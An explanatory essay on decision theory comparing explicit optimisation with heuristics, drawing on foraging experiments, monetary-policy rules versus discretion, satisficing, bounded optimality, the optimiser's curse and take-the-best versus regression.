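# Explicit optimisation of a fixed objective versus heuristic strategies in complex environments

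## Explicit optimisers, heuristics and the score that judges them

An animal, a person or a firm can choose an action in two broad ways. One is to fix an aim, predict the result of each available action, and take the one that best serves the aim. The other is to follow an instinct, a habit or a rule of thumb that selects an action directly from a few cues. Economists, biologists, statisticians and psychologists have long argued over which works better, especially in environments too complicated to describe in full. In monetary policy, the dispute is called rules versus discretion. In the study of animal behaviour, it concerns questions such as when a bird should leave one bush for the next.

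### A forager with two ways to decide

Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, turned the bird's problem into a computer game and paid 100 people to play it. The player fishes at a pond where caught fish are not replaced. Fish surface at random, at a rate of 0.005 per second for each fish still in the water, so one surfaces about every 20 seconds when ten remain and about every 100 seconds when two remain. The skill lies in choosing when to walk to a fresh pond. The player can do this at any time, but in most versions of the game the walk takes 25 seconds.

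An explicit optimiser represents an objective, predicts the results of its options and picks the option that ranks highest. At the pond, such a player would use the number of fish caught so far, the time spent and the known spread of fish across ponds to estimate how many remain, then compare the value of staying with the value of leaving. Dynamic programming, a method that values each choice by the best choices that can follow it, gives the exact answer.

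A heuristic, or rule of thumb, uses a few cues to choose an action without comparing all the options by an objective. For example, the player might leave a pond after 36 seconds without a fish, which requires only a sense of time. Hutchinson and colleagues found by simulation that this rule catches 97% as many fish as the optimal policy when some ponds are rich and others poor (about 82 in a 45-minute session, against 84). The best rule of this kind, waiting 40 seconds, catches 88% as many as the optimal policy when nearly all ponds hold the same number of fish.

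The two ways of deciding can also produce identical behaviour. If fish are scattered over the ponds at random, the optimal policy is to fish every pond for the same length of time, about 93 seconds, however many fish turn up. A player who follows an egg timer set to that time does the same as the optimiser without calculating anything. Behaviour that fits the maximisation of some function, whatever process produces it, is called as-if maximisation, and economists often mean no more than this by rationality. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues explain in *The roots of rationality* that any choices satisfying certain axioms of consistency count as maximising a stable ranking, however the chooser made them. So a finding that animals forage almost optimally does not show that they optimise, because a crude rule can also produce good foraging.

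### Objective and score, designer and executor

Two further distinctions matter because arguments on this subject often slide across them. The first separates the score, the outside measure by which an agent succeeds or fails, from the objective, which is what the agent itself tries to maximise. For a wild animal the score is offspring; its objective, if it has one, may be food or safety. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, write the relation as

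$U = \Pi + B$

where $\Pi$ is the player's actual payoff (the score), $U$ is the payoff the player perceives and maximises (the objective), and $B$ is whatever drives the two apart. An altruist's $B$ is some positive fraction of the other player's payoff, and a spiteful player's is a negative one. When $B$ is zero the player maximises the score itself.

The second distinction is between the process that designs a rule and the agent that follows it. *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes how the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* measures a possible nest site, usually an irregular crack in a rock. The ant wanders inside for a fixed period, laying a scent trail, and leaves. On a second visit it wanders again and registers how often it crosses the old trail, which happens more often in a smaller cavity. Nests of half the area produced 1.96 times as many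 crossings. The ant does not calculate the area, but natural selection has had a very long time to tune the procedure. Likewise, the 36-second threshold at the pond came from simulations of five million ponds, so a player who follows it does not have to optimise. The success of a heuristic is therefore evidence only against optimising on the spot, not against optimisation in general.

### Why the optimiser ought to win

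The case for the explicit optimiser fits in a few lines. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent in situation $s$, and let $V(a,s)$ be the average score that follows from action $a$. The optimiser takes the action $a^*$ for which $V$ is highest. A rule prescribes some action $r(s)$. But $r(s)$ is itself a member of $A$, so

$V(a^*,s) \ge V(r(s),s)$.

The optimiser can choose any action the rule would choose, and it departs from the rule only for a better one. The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions if $A$ contains plans instead of single actions. The result holds on average, so an unlucky optimiser can still score lower than a lucky follower of rules.

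Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, recalls that until 1977 this dominance argument exposed the weakness in Milton Friedman's case for binding a central bank to a fixed rule for money growth. If a particular rule would steady the economy, a central bank with discretion could always follow it and still be free to change course.

The argument is valid, given four conditions:

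1. The agent's objective is the score.
2. Its model of the world is accurate.
3. Deliberation costs nothing.
4. Nobody reacts to what kind of agent this is.

Suppose a player has 45 minutes to catch as many fish as possible. Every pond starts with ten fish, each catch takes three seconds to land, and walking to the next pond takes 25 seconds. The best strategy is to take four fish from each pond, for a total of about 81. Now suppose the player instead tries to keep the wait for the next fish as short as possible. With five fish left, the expected wait is 40 seconds, against 45 for walking to a fresh pond and fishing there, so the player stays. With four left, the expected wait rises to 50 seconds, so the player leaves. This player takes six fish from each pond and catches about 76 in all, fewer than a player who mechanically takes four from each, even though the calculation is correct. The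 real players in the experiment did stay far too long, and Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that an urge to minimise delay may partly explain this. Natural selection can equip an animal with a similar proxy that only loosely tracks the number of its offspring.

In the model, Hutchinson and colleagues also tuned each policy to one kind of environment and then used it in another. The figures below give each policy's catch as a share of the best possible catch in the environment where it was used. "Clustered" means that some ponds are very rich and others very poor.

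| Tuned to | Used in | Optimal policy | Leave after a fixed time without a fish | Leave after a fixed time at the pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | Clustered | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Even | Clustered | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Clustered | Even | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Clustered, 15-second walk | Clustered, 25-second walk | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The score collapses to 0.41 because the optimal policy for identical ponds amounts to leaving after a set number of catches, so a player who follows it keeps waiting at a pond that never held that many fish. A player who leaves after a long blank spell does not need to know how the fish are spread, because the blank spell is itself a sign of a poor pond. In the last row, the model is wrong about the length of the walk, but the computed policy still beats both rules. An optimiser with an inaccurate model is therefore not guaranteed to win, but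 whether it loses depends on where the error lies. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accordingly judge a heuristic by its ecological rationality, meaning the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment in which the agent uses it, and do not call any heuristic good or bad in itself.

In the clustered ponds, the optimiser's advantage over the 36-second rule is 3%, which is equivalent to 81 seconds of a 45-minute session. If the player stops fishing for longer than that in total to work out when to leave, the rule catches more fish. Many agents are at a greater disadvantage, because finding the optimum for some problems can take more computation than anyone can carry out. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer mention the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of many cities. This difficulty makes satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, appealing.

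**The reactions of others.** Without the fourth condition, when people react to what they expect an optimiser to do, it can lose even with the right objective, perfect knowledge and unlimited time to think. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people do build there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. People who know that the government always does what is best in the circumstances will expect this protection, and so they build. If they knew that it would never build levees, they would stay off the flood plain and the government would avoid the expense.

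The dominance argument fails here because the settlers respond to the government's reputation. An optimising government can refuse to build levees at any moment, as the argument requires, but it cannot have the reputation of a government that would refuse. Kydland and Prescott locate the error in the mathematics. Choosing the best policy in each period takes people's earlier decisions as given, and so ignores how those decisions were affected by the policy people expected. The result matches the best overall plan only if that effect is zero or the earlier decisions make no difference to the objective. The example also requires some observability, the degree to which others can tell what an agent wants or which rule it follows. Kydland and Prescott assume only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events, not that they have perfect foresight.

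A defender of optimisation can fairly reply that the government should compare whole rules in advance, choose the best one and bind itself to it. Kydland and Prescott recommend much the same, and point out that economists already think about patents this way. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, yet hardly anyone proposes a patent office that decides on that basis. This reply justifies optimisation by the designer of the rule, but not by the agent who carries it out, who must not reopen the question once the houses are built.

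### Selection between types

Where agents reproduce, copy one another or compete for wealth, the score also determines which types of agent become common. Selection is payoff-monotonic when types with higher scores grow faster than types with lower scores. Heifetz and colleagues note that this can happen through inheritance, imitation of successful agents, or successful agents gaining a larger share of business. A type's growth depends only on its score, regardless of how its members make decisions.

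When all four conditions hold, a small advantage is enough for optimisers to spread. In the clustered ponds, optimisers score 1.00 and followers of the 36-second rule score 0.97. If foragers leave offspring in proportion to their catch, the ratio of optimisers to rule-followers rises by about 3% a generation, so optimisers that begin as 1% of the population make up half of it after about 150 generations.

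The comparison changes when a forager's score depends on whom it meets. Suppose foragers meet in pairs at a pond that has room for one. If one holds the pond and the other gives way, the holder scores 3 and the other scores 1 at a poorer spot. If both hold, they fight and each scores 0. One type of forager, the adjuster, is an explicit optimiser that recognises what the other will do and makes the best reply. When two adjusters meet, whichever arrived first holds and the other gives way, so each averages 2. The other type, the stubborn forager, always holds. An adjuster's best reply to a stubborn forager is to give way, since 1 is better than 0.

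In a population of adjusters, everyone averages 2, but a single stubborn newcomer scores 3 at every meeting. When stubborn foragers are 10% of the population, they average 2.7 and the adjusters 1.9, so the stubborn foragers keep spreading. They do not take over, because they meet each other more often as their share grows. At 80%, they average 0.6 and the adjusters 1.2, so the stubborn foragers' share falls. Both types average 1.5 when each is half the population.

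An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, cannot be invaded by a rare alternative. Neither type here qualifies on its own, but the even mixture is stable in that selection restores it after a small disturbance. A stable population does not necessarily do well. Selection lowered the average score here from 2 to 1.5, even though the higher-scoring type grew faster at every step.

### What "complex" can mean

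People who say that heuristics (or optimisers) do better in complex environments may mean different things by "complex". Very many options strain the third condition because comparing them all takes time, though a rule that looks at only a few can miss the best. Scarce data strain the second condition. In 45 minutes of play, subjects in the fishing experiment showed little sign of adapting to how the fish were spread. In 92 out of 100 cases, the player stayed longer at ponds that had yielded more, even where the optimal policy called for the opposite. Hutchinson and colleagues think the spread may be too hard to learn in that time.

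Whether change favours heuristics or explicit optimisation depends on its speed. Bhui and colleagues observe that fixed traits suffice in an environment that stays the same for a long time, while frequent change within a lifetime favours thinking and learning. Situations that neither the agent nor its ancestors have met raise a separate problem, because a rule may be applied where it does not work. In laboratory tests, animals tend to choose a small amount of food soon over a longer wait that would bring more food per unit of time in the long run. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report a proposed explanation that the same preference for quick gains works well when an animal is deciding whether to leave a patch, but that its ancestors never faced the laboratory choice. An optimiser could in principle work out the new problem from scratch, but only if its model has room for what is new, and Hutchinson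 and Gigerenzer stress that in many real decisions nobody can even list the possible outcomes.

Other agents make an environment complex in another way, and they can favour either explicit optimisers or heuristics. A forager that never calculates or changes its behaviour does better when the other foragers adjust to what it does, while one that calculates its best reply does better when the others never change theirs.

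## When deciding itself is costly

The dominance argument compares the best action with the action a rule would pick, as though finding either took no effort. In practice an agent spends time, energy or money working out what to do, and it can easily spend more than the better choice is worth, so even an agent with the right objective and an accurate model of the world can still lose.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

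Economic theory traditionally assumes an agent who can value every possible outcome, rank them all and attach a probability to each. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity. He estimated that in chess, eight moves by each player from a mid-game position allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences. When he searched two such positions for a line of play leading to a clearly won position, not necessarily the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

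Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. The level rises when the agent finds good options easily and falls when it finds few, so a search that starts with too high a level still ends.

Simon defends sorting house prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, even though this seems to ignore that a seller who would accept $15,000 would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He argues that the seller may never get to choose between those two offers, because buyers can turn up one after another, each wanting an answer before the next arrives.

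To put numbers on this, suppose that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier offers, and that each look at an offer costs 0.02. The agent's score is the offer it accepts minus the cost of its looks. If it accepts the first offer above a threshold $t$, each look succeeds with probability $1-t$, so it needs $1/(1-t)$ looks on average. The offer it accepts averages $(1+t)/2$. Its average score is therefore

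$W(t) = \dfrac{1+t}{2} - \dfrac{0.02}{1-t}$

With a threshold of 0.8, the agent on average examines five offers, pays 0.10 for them and accepts an offer worth 0.90, which leaves 0.80. An agent that always examines a batch of $n$ offers and takes the best scores $n/(n+1) - 0.02n$ on average. This score peaks at only about 0.74, with six offers, and is slightly below zero with 50. The agent that examines six pays to see five more offers even when the first is worth 0.95, and it stops after six even when all of them are poor.

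The threshold of 0.8 is the point at which the expected benefit of one more look equals its cost. If an agent can already have $t$, another look brings an average improvement of $(1-t)^2/2$, which equals the cost of 0.02 when $t$ is 0.8. Radner, in *Satisficing*, cites the general result that if the offers are independent draws from a known distribution and every look costs the same, no policy beats accepting the first offer that meets a suitable aspiration level. Satisficing is therefore optimal here, but the theorist did the optimising to find the threshold, and the agent only compares each offer with it.

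The threshold does not have to be exact. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 each score 0.75, and every threshold between them scores higher, so an agent could be far from the best threshold and still beat the best batch. Setting the threshold far too high is a worse mistake than setting it far too low. A threshold of 0.95 requires 20 looks on average and lowers the score to about 0.58.

A larger difficulty is that the agent may not know what offers to expect. In an appendix, Simon derives the optimal acceptance price for a house on each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, and points out that the calculation needs almost complete information about future offers. He suggests that a seller without this information will start with a high price, watch the offers and gradually adjust. The table compares average scores for three other rules and a crude version of this strategy,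 in which the seller first demands 0.95 and lowers the demand by 0.05 after each rejected offer. In the second market, no offer exceeds 0.7.

| Rule | Offers from 0 to 1 | Offers from 0 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer above 0.8 | 0.80 | never accepts |
| Accept the first offer above 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Start at 0.95, lower the demand by 0.05 each time | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Take the best of six | 0.74 | 0.48 |

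With the threshold that is optimal in the good market, an agent in the poor market searches forever and its search costs keep growing. Lowering the threshold during the search avoids this, and in the good market it beats the batch agent without any estimate of the odds. But in the poor market the threshold starts too high for any of the first six looks to succeed, and the batch agent does better. Whether satisficing beats comparing several options therefore depends on whether the starting threshold suits the market and on how fast the threshold falls.

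Radner notes that in some simple and plausible search problems, no aspiration level is optimal, even one that changes with the offers seen so far. For example, suppose there are two kinds of market. In one, every offer is 0.5. In the other, half the offers are 0.6 and half are 1. An agent should accept an offer of 0.5, because nothing better will come, but refuse the higher offer of 0.6 and pay another 0.02 for an even chance of 1.

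### Deciding how long to decide

An optimiser can include the cost of searching in its calculations. In George Stigler's influential 1961 analysis, the buyer of a second-hand car keeps searching until the cost of another look equals the expected gain. Simon objected in his 1978 Nobel lecture that this makes the agent's problem harder. The buyer now has to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complex to work out, and a firm has to calculate both its supply and demand curves and the benefit of knowing them more accurately.

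Thinking about a choice takes time, so the agent should first decide how much thought the choice deserves. That decision also takes time, as does deciding how much thought to give it, and so on. Radner remarks that at some level it is no longer fruitful to assume that the agent searches optimally. Bhui and colleagues conclude that every decision system must have some inflexible core that stops the regress, and that learning or evolution may have shaped this core. Every real optimiser therefore relies at some point on a rule it does not work out for itself.

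Optimising can still be worthwhile if the result is used often enough. In the example with offers from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.8 brings in 0.063 more per search than the best batch. If working out the threshold costs as much as ten looks, or 0.20, the extra gains exceed that cost by the fourth search. The calculation is therefore worthwhile for a dealer who sells every week, but not for a person who sells one house in a lifetime. An animal that inherits a good threshold does not need to do the calculation.

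Simon describes two ways to proceed when the exact optimum cannot be computed. One can simplify the problem until its optimum is computable, or keep the problem realistic and accept a solution that is good enough. He took the first approach with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth when they planned production for a company with uncertain orders. They assumed that all the company's costs were quadratic, which gave them a simple linear rule that required only the average forecast of sales, not the full range of possibilities. The rule is optimal under that assumption but at best satisfactory for the real company. Simon concludes that neither approach is better in general. His example also makes the distinction between optimisers and satisficers less sharp, because someone who optimises a simplified model has already accepted a model that is good enough.

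Attention is also limited, and Radner analyses a common way of rationing it, "putting out fires", in which a manager always works on whichever activity is doing worst. Each activity tends to improve while the manager works on it and to deteriorate otherwise. Suppose an activity gains three points a week on average when the manager works on it and loses one otherwise. If the manager divides attention equally among three activities, each gains a third of a point a week on average, but with four there is no average gain.

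Radner counts the manager as surviving if no activity ever falls to zero. Under his assumptions, if any way of dividing attention offers some chance of surviving forever, so does putting out fires. The manager has such a chance with three activities, but with four no policy provides one, however much calculation goes into it. The result doesn't establish how large the chance is, so a manager who calculates might still survive more often than one who puts out fires.

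### Choosing procedures instead of actions

Another response to the regress is to stop optimising single decisions and optimise the procedure that makes them. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reach this proposal by way of three stricter ideals:

- **Perfect rationality** requires the best action at every instant. No agent can achieve this in a non-trivial environment, because choosing takes time.
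- **Calculative rationality** requires the agent to find, eventually, the action that would have been best when it started to think. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- **Metalevel rationality** requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. This leads straight back to the regress, and Russell and Subramanian observe that working out how best to think about a problem is often harder than the problem.

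Bounded optimality means having the best decision procedure that the agent's limited time, memory and computation allow. Write $L_M$ for the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $V(l)$ for the average score when $M$ runs program $l$ in its environment, including the effect of any delay. The bounded-optimal program is

$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l)$

This has the same form as the dominance argument, with programs in place of actions. But a program that follows a rule of thumb also belongs to $L_M$, and it may be the best one. The best program depends on the agent's speed as well as the environment. At the clustered fishing ponds, the 36-second rule beats the optimal policy once a player's calculations take more than 81 seconds of the session. A fuller account would also penalise a program's complexity, which matters most when one agent must play many different games.

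Bounded optimality avoids the regress of deciding how to decide only because a designer chooses the agent's program. The agent runs that program without comparing it with alternatives, and the time the designer spent choosing it does not count against the agent's score. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines in a broad class of environments where time matters, with automated mail sorting as their example. Bhui and colleagues hold that bounded optimality can only be an approximation for an agent that has to find its own procedure while it acts.

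Psychologists use the same idea to explain how people think. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. They start from the claim that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and narrow these down by asking which would make the best use of the time and capacity people have. They argue that this approach can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. A shortcut that looks like a mistake might be the best a mind can do without spending too much time or effort.

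Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the danger that, without clear constraints, a theorist could explain any behaviour as optimal in some form. In the search example, someone who accepts the first offer above 0.6 seems to stop too early if a look costs 0.02. But 0.6 is the right threshold if a look costs 0.08, and every other threshold between 0 and 1 is right for some cost. To claim that the searcher makes optimal use of limited resources, a theorist has to measure the cost of a look independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

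### How hard it is to find a good rule

Finding a heuristic can take a lot of computation, even if using it takes little. Those who favour heuristics often mention only the computation needed to use one. Suppose a rule checks cues one at a time and bases its decision on the first one that distinguishes the options, so that its success depends on the order of the cues. Fifteen cues can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, and a computer testing a million orders a second would need about two weeks to try them all. With 20 cues, it would need about 77,000 years.

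A problem with many possibilities can still be easy if some method skips most of them, but for some problems computer scientists know of no such method. Suppose a forager should flee from any of 100 predators and otherwise stay put. Cues such as a shadow, a smell or a snapping twig each reveal some of the predators and never occur when the forager is safe. The forager can attend to only a few cues, so it needs the smallest set that reveals every predator. Finding that set is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Every known method that solves all such problems exactly becomes impractically slow as the problems grow, and most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists. Once it has found those cues, however, the forager can follow a simple heuristic and flee if any of them occurs.

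This is a serious objection to the argument that agents must use well-chosen heuristics because optimisation is intractable. If choosing the heuristics well is also intractable, the argument only replaces one intractable problem with another. The objection applies equally to bounded optimality, which requires the best program a machine can run.

The objection is weaker against the claim that agents often have good heuristics, because hardness results concern exact solutions and worst cases. The forager's designer could start with the cue that reveals the most predators, then repeatedly add the cue that reveals the most of those remaining, until every predator is covered. With 100 predators, this never produces more than about five times the minimum number of cues, and it often does much better. A rule can also spread by natural selection without being the best possible, as long as it does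 better than its rivals. The objection doesn't favour calculating on the spot either, because an agent that does so may face an equally hard problem every time it acts, whereas a designer has to find a heuristic only once.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a single method that finds good solutions in every environment, so rules still have to be matched to circumstances. Suppose an agent may open two of three closed boxes, and each box either holds a prize or is empty. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and whichever two the agent opens, it finds at least one prize in six of them. Choosing the second box based on what the first one held makes no difference, because whatever that was, each remaining box is as likely to be full as empty across the eight cases. The same reasoning applies to any number of boxes and any range of values. Averaged over every possible way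 of filling the boxes, all searches that never open the same box twice perform equally well.

Bhui and colleagues conclude that every assumption a method relies on will mislead in some environment. An agent still has to make assumptions, because without them it could not draw any conclusions from what it has seen. For example, someone learning to recognise animals does better by assuming that species fall into broader groups and that similar animals share traits, although one could imagine a world where this was false.

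In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a related result for agents that learn as they act. They define a strong and a weak sense in which an agent might become optimal in the long run. No agent can be optimal in the strong sense. Whether an agent can be optimal in the weak sense depends on how much weight later rewards carry, and even when one can, no computer could run it.

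Some methods can still be better than others in the world that agents inhabit. The no-free-lunch average gives equal weight to every conceivable arrangement, and the great majority of arrangements have no pattern. Suppose that the values in a row of 100 boxes climb steadily to a single peak and then fall. An agent that knows this can open two neighbouring boxes in the middle, discard the half of the row on the lower side, and repeat. It finds the peak in at most 14 looks, while in a row filled at random it might have to open all 100 boxes. The theorems apply to any search, whether it follows a rule of thumb or an elaborate calculation, so they do not favour heuristics over explicit optimisation. Nor do they show which of the two makes better use of existing structure.

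### When the score points the wrong way

An agent that follows rising values will find the best box only if the values rise all the way to it. Suppose the values in the row rise to 60 at box 20, fall to 10 at box 50, then climb to 100 at box 90. An agent that starts at the left and moves to the next box only when that box holds more will stop at box 20. Researchers call a search problem deceptive when improving the score step by step leads to a dead end like this.

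A standard example is a maze in which a simulated robot must reach the top left corner. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) explains that selecting robots for how close they get to the corner leaves them stuck behind walls near it, because the way out first leads away from the goal. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a remedy called novelty search, which ignores the distance to the goal and selects robots for doing something that earlier robots have not done. They found that it solved deceptive problems more consistently than pursuing the objective directly.

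In novelty search, success still means that the robot reaches the corner, but closeness to the corner no longer guides the search. An explicit optimiser that could compare all complete routes through the maze would not be deceived, since the right route ends with the highest score. Deception is a problem for agents that cannot make this comparison and have to judge partial progress.

Boldi and colleagues offer a different remedy, which keeps the objective but splits it into parts. In one of their tests, a knight must visit each of the 64 squares of a chessboard exactly once. Even a tour that covers 63 squares may be no help in finding a complete tour, which could look quite different. The single objective is the number of squares the knight visits before it breaks a rule. Splitting it into four means counting the visits in each quarter of the board separately.

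To select each parent for the next generation, the computer then takes the parts in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then only the best of those on the next, until one remains. Suppose one tour covers ten squares in every quarter and another covers 16 in the first quarter and five in each of the rest. The even tour has the higher total, 40 against 31, so it would always win on the single objective. With the objective split up, the lopsided tour wins whenever the first quarter is considered first, which happens a quarter of the time. Candidates that excel in one respect therefore survive long enough to contribute to a better solution later.

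The researchers compared splitting the objective with MAP-Elites, which preserves diversity directly by keeping the best candidate found for each possible end position. Both methods tested the same number of candidates, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. On the chessboard, splitting the objective into 16 or 64 parts produced longer tours than MAP-Elites. In the deceptive maze, MAP-Elites and every split version reached the goal, but the split versions were faster. The single objective failed to reach it.

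These results are evidence against the view that solving a deceptive problem requires abandoning the objective, but they cover only two deceptive problems and do not include novelty search. The simple optimiser that always prefers the higher total still failed in the maze. The split versions also depended on the designer's choices. In a variant of the maze without deception, where the aim was to find robots that reach many different places, Boldi and colleagues found that the choice of split mattered more, and that parts unrelated to a robot's location could leave much of the maze unexplored.

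## When the model is estimated from little data

An agent's model may be wrong because the agent had to build it from only a few observations, even if the agent has unlimited computation and the world never changes.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out what became the standard theory of maximising expected utility. Savage meant it for what he called small worlds, where the agent knows every state that could occur and what each action would lead to in each state. Roulette is an example, whereas choosing a career belongs to a large world because nobody can list everything that might happen. Many decisions fall in between, because the agent knows its options and which facts might matter but has to estimate from a sample how much each fact counts. Most comparisons of heuristics with statistical methods concern these intermediate decisions, which are easier for an optimiser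 than those in a large world.

### Why a biased guess can be the better one

Suppose the ponds in a district hold 12 fish on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and two newcomers, a counter and a guesser, want to predict how many fish the next pond holds. The counter counts the fish in four ponds and predicts their average. The guesser counts nothing and predicts 10, because that is the average in the districts he already knows.

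If the counter repeated the exercise with many different sets of four ponds, her estimates would centre on the true average, so her method has no bias. But each estimate depends on which ponds she happened to visit, and the estimates would scatter with a variance of 36/4, or 9. The guesser's method has a bias of 2 and no variance. Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

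$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$

The variation between ponds contributes noise of 36, which neither newcomer can reduce. The remaining error is 9 for the counter and 4 for the guesser. The counter's error would equal the guesser's if she visited nine ponds, and would be lower if she visited more.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same trade-off with temperatures. They invented a place where the daily temperature follows a cubic curve over the year, took samples of 30 noisy readings, and fitted curves of increasing flexibility. Curves at least as flexible as a cubic have no bias, because they can match the true pattern. But the prediction error grew with each step beyond the cubic, because more flexible curves also fit the noise in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting. A quadratic curve, which can't match the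 true pattern, predicted better than a curve of degree ten.

### The optimiser's curse

Estimation errors do more damage when an agent uses the estimates to choose. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 0.5 and ten others are worth nothing. The agent has only an estimate for each of the ten, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Any one of these estimates stays below 0.5 with probability 0.691, so the chance that at least one of them exceeds 0.5 is

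$1 - 0.691^{10} \approx 0.975$

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate therefore gets nothing 97.5% of the time and scores about 0.01 on average. An agent that follows the rule "take the one you know" scores 0.5 every time.

Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive. The highest of the ten averages 1.54, although every option is worth nothing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The winner's curse is a similar effect among builders bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

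The curse is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When all three are worth the same, the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. With gaps of 1 between the true values, the shortfall is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of 2, the shortfall is 0.21 and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from their 2007 correction, which replaced much smaller shortfalls in the original paper.

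Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the optimiser may be making good decisions and only expecting too much from them. If the true values of the ten uncertain options in the example instead scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 2.18, and the option it belongs to is worth about 1.09 on average. The agent gets half of what it expected, but more than twice what it would have earned by taking the known option.

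An optimiser can also correct for the curse by discounting unreliable estimates. Suppose the agent starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing any estimates, that uncertain options of this kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with new evidence, then multiplies each estimate by $0.5^2/(0.5^2+1^2)$, or 0.2. The agent now chooses an uncertain option over the known one only if its estimate is above 2.5. At least one of ten worthless options has such an estimate only 6% of the time, so the agent's average score in the original example rises from 0.01 to 0.47, even though the prior was not exactly right.

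### Two rules that leave information out

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein made a test case of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The agent knows several features of each city, such as whether it is a state capital, and uses them as cues. The heuristic that they called take-the-best has three steps:

1. Rank the cues by validity. Among past pairs in which only one city had the feature, the cue's validity is the share in which that city was the larger. If cities with a top-division football team were larger in 19 of 20 such pairs, the validity is 0.95.
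2. Go down the list until a cue distinguishes the two cities.
3. Choose the city that the cue favours, and ignore all the remaining cues.

Tallying is simpler still. The agent weights all cues equally and picks the city that more of them favour, much as an investor might split money equally among funds instead of estimating how much to put in each.

Suppose neither Town A nor Town B has a football team. Town A is a state capital (validity 0.8), while Town B has a university (0.75) and a fast rail station (0.7). Take-the-best skips the football cue, stops at the state capital cue and picks Town A. Tallying picks Town B by two cues to one.

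The better bet depends on how much the cues overlap. A cue with validity $v$ is right with odds of $v/(1-v)$, which gives 4 for the capital, 3 for the university and about 2.3 for the station. If the cues err independently, their odds multiply, so the university and station together give odds of 7 for Town B, against 4 for Town A. If the station adds nothing to the university cue, the odds for Town B are only 3, and Town A is the better bet.

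Linear regression, the standard statistical method for weighing several cues at once, accounts for these overlaps. Nine cues form 36 pairs, each with its own degree of overlap, and estimates of these overlaps from a small sample can easily be misleading. Take-the-best needs only nine validities and uses only their order. Tallying needs only the direction in which each cue points.

Leaving out the overlaps costs nothing in some environments. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof by Katsikopoulos and Martignon that take-the-best is optimal if the cues err independently and each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Writing $o_i$ for the odds of the $i$-th cue, the condition is

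$\log o_i > \sum_{k>i} \log o_k$

In the example, this would hold if the university had a validity of 0.65 and the station 0.6. Multiplied together, their odds would be about 2.8, too low to outweigh the odds of 4 for the state capital. A full calculation would then always give the same answer as take-the-best.

An agent with very little experience may not be able to rank the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention a variant for this situation, in which the agent stops as soon as two cues favour the same option. This variant works well when checking cues takes little effort, and the order in which the agent checks them matters little.

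### Contests with regression and machine learning

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) compared take-the-best with regression and several simpler ways of adding up cues, using nine cues about 83 German cities. Each method learned from some of the cities and then judged pairs drawn from all of them. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) describes the scores of take-the-best, regression and tallying as almost identical, although take-the-best retrieved only about a third of the features. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that take-the-best was more accurate than the other two. Even a tie would have surprised the experienced decision theorists in the researchers' audiences, who consistently guessed that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 percentage points below regression.

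Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) extended the comparison to 20 datasets, on tasks such as comparing the dropout rates of Chicago high schools, house prices and how long different mammals sleep. Half of the datasets came from a regression textbook, so the researchers had not simply picked cases that suited heuristics. They used cross-validation, fitting each method to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Regression fitted the known data best, but take-the-best and tallying were both more accurate on average on new data. Take-the-best was the most accurate, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

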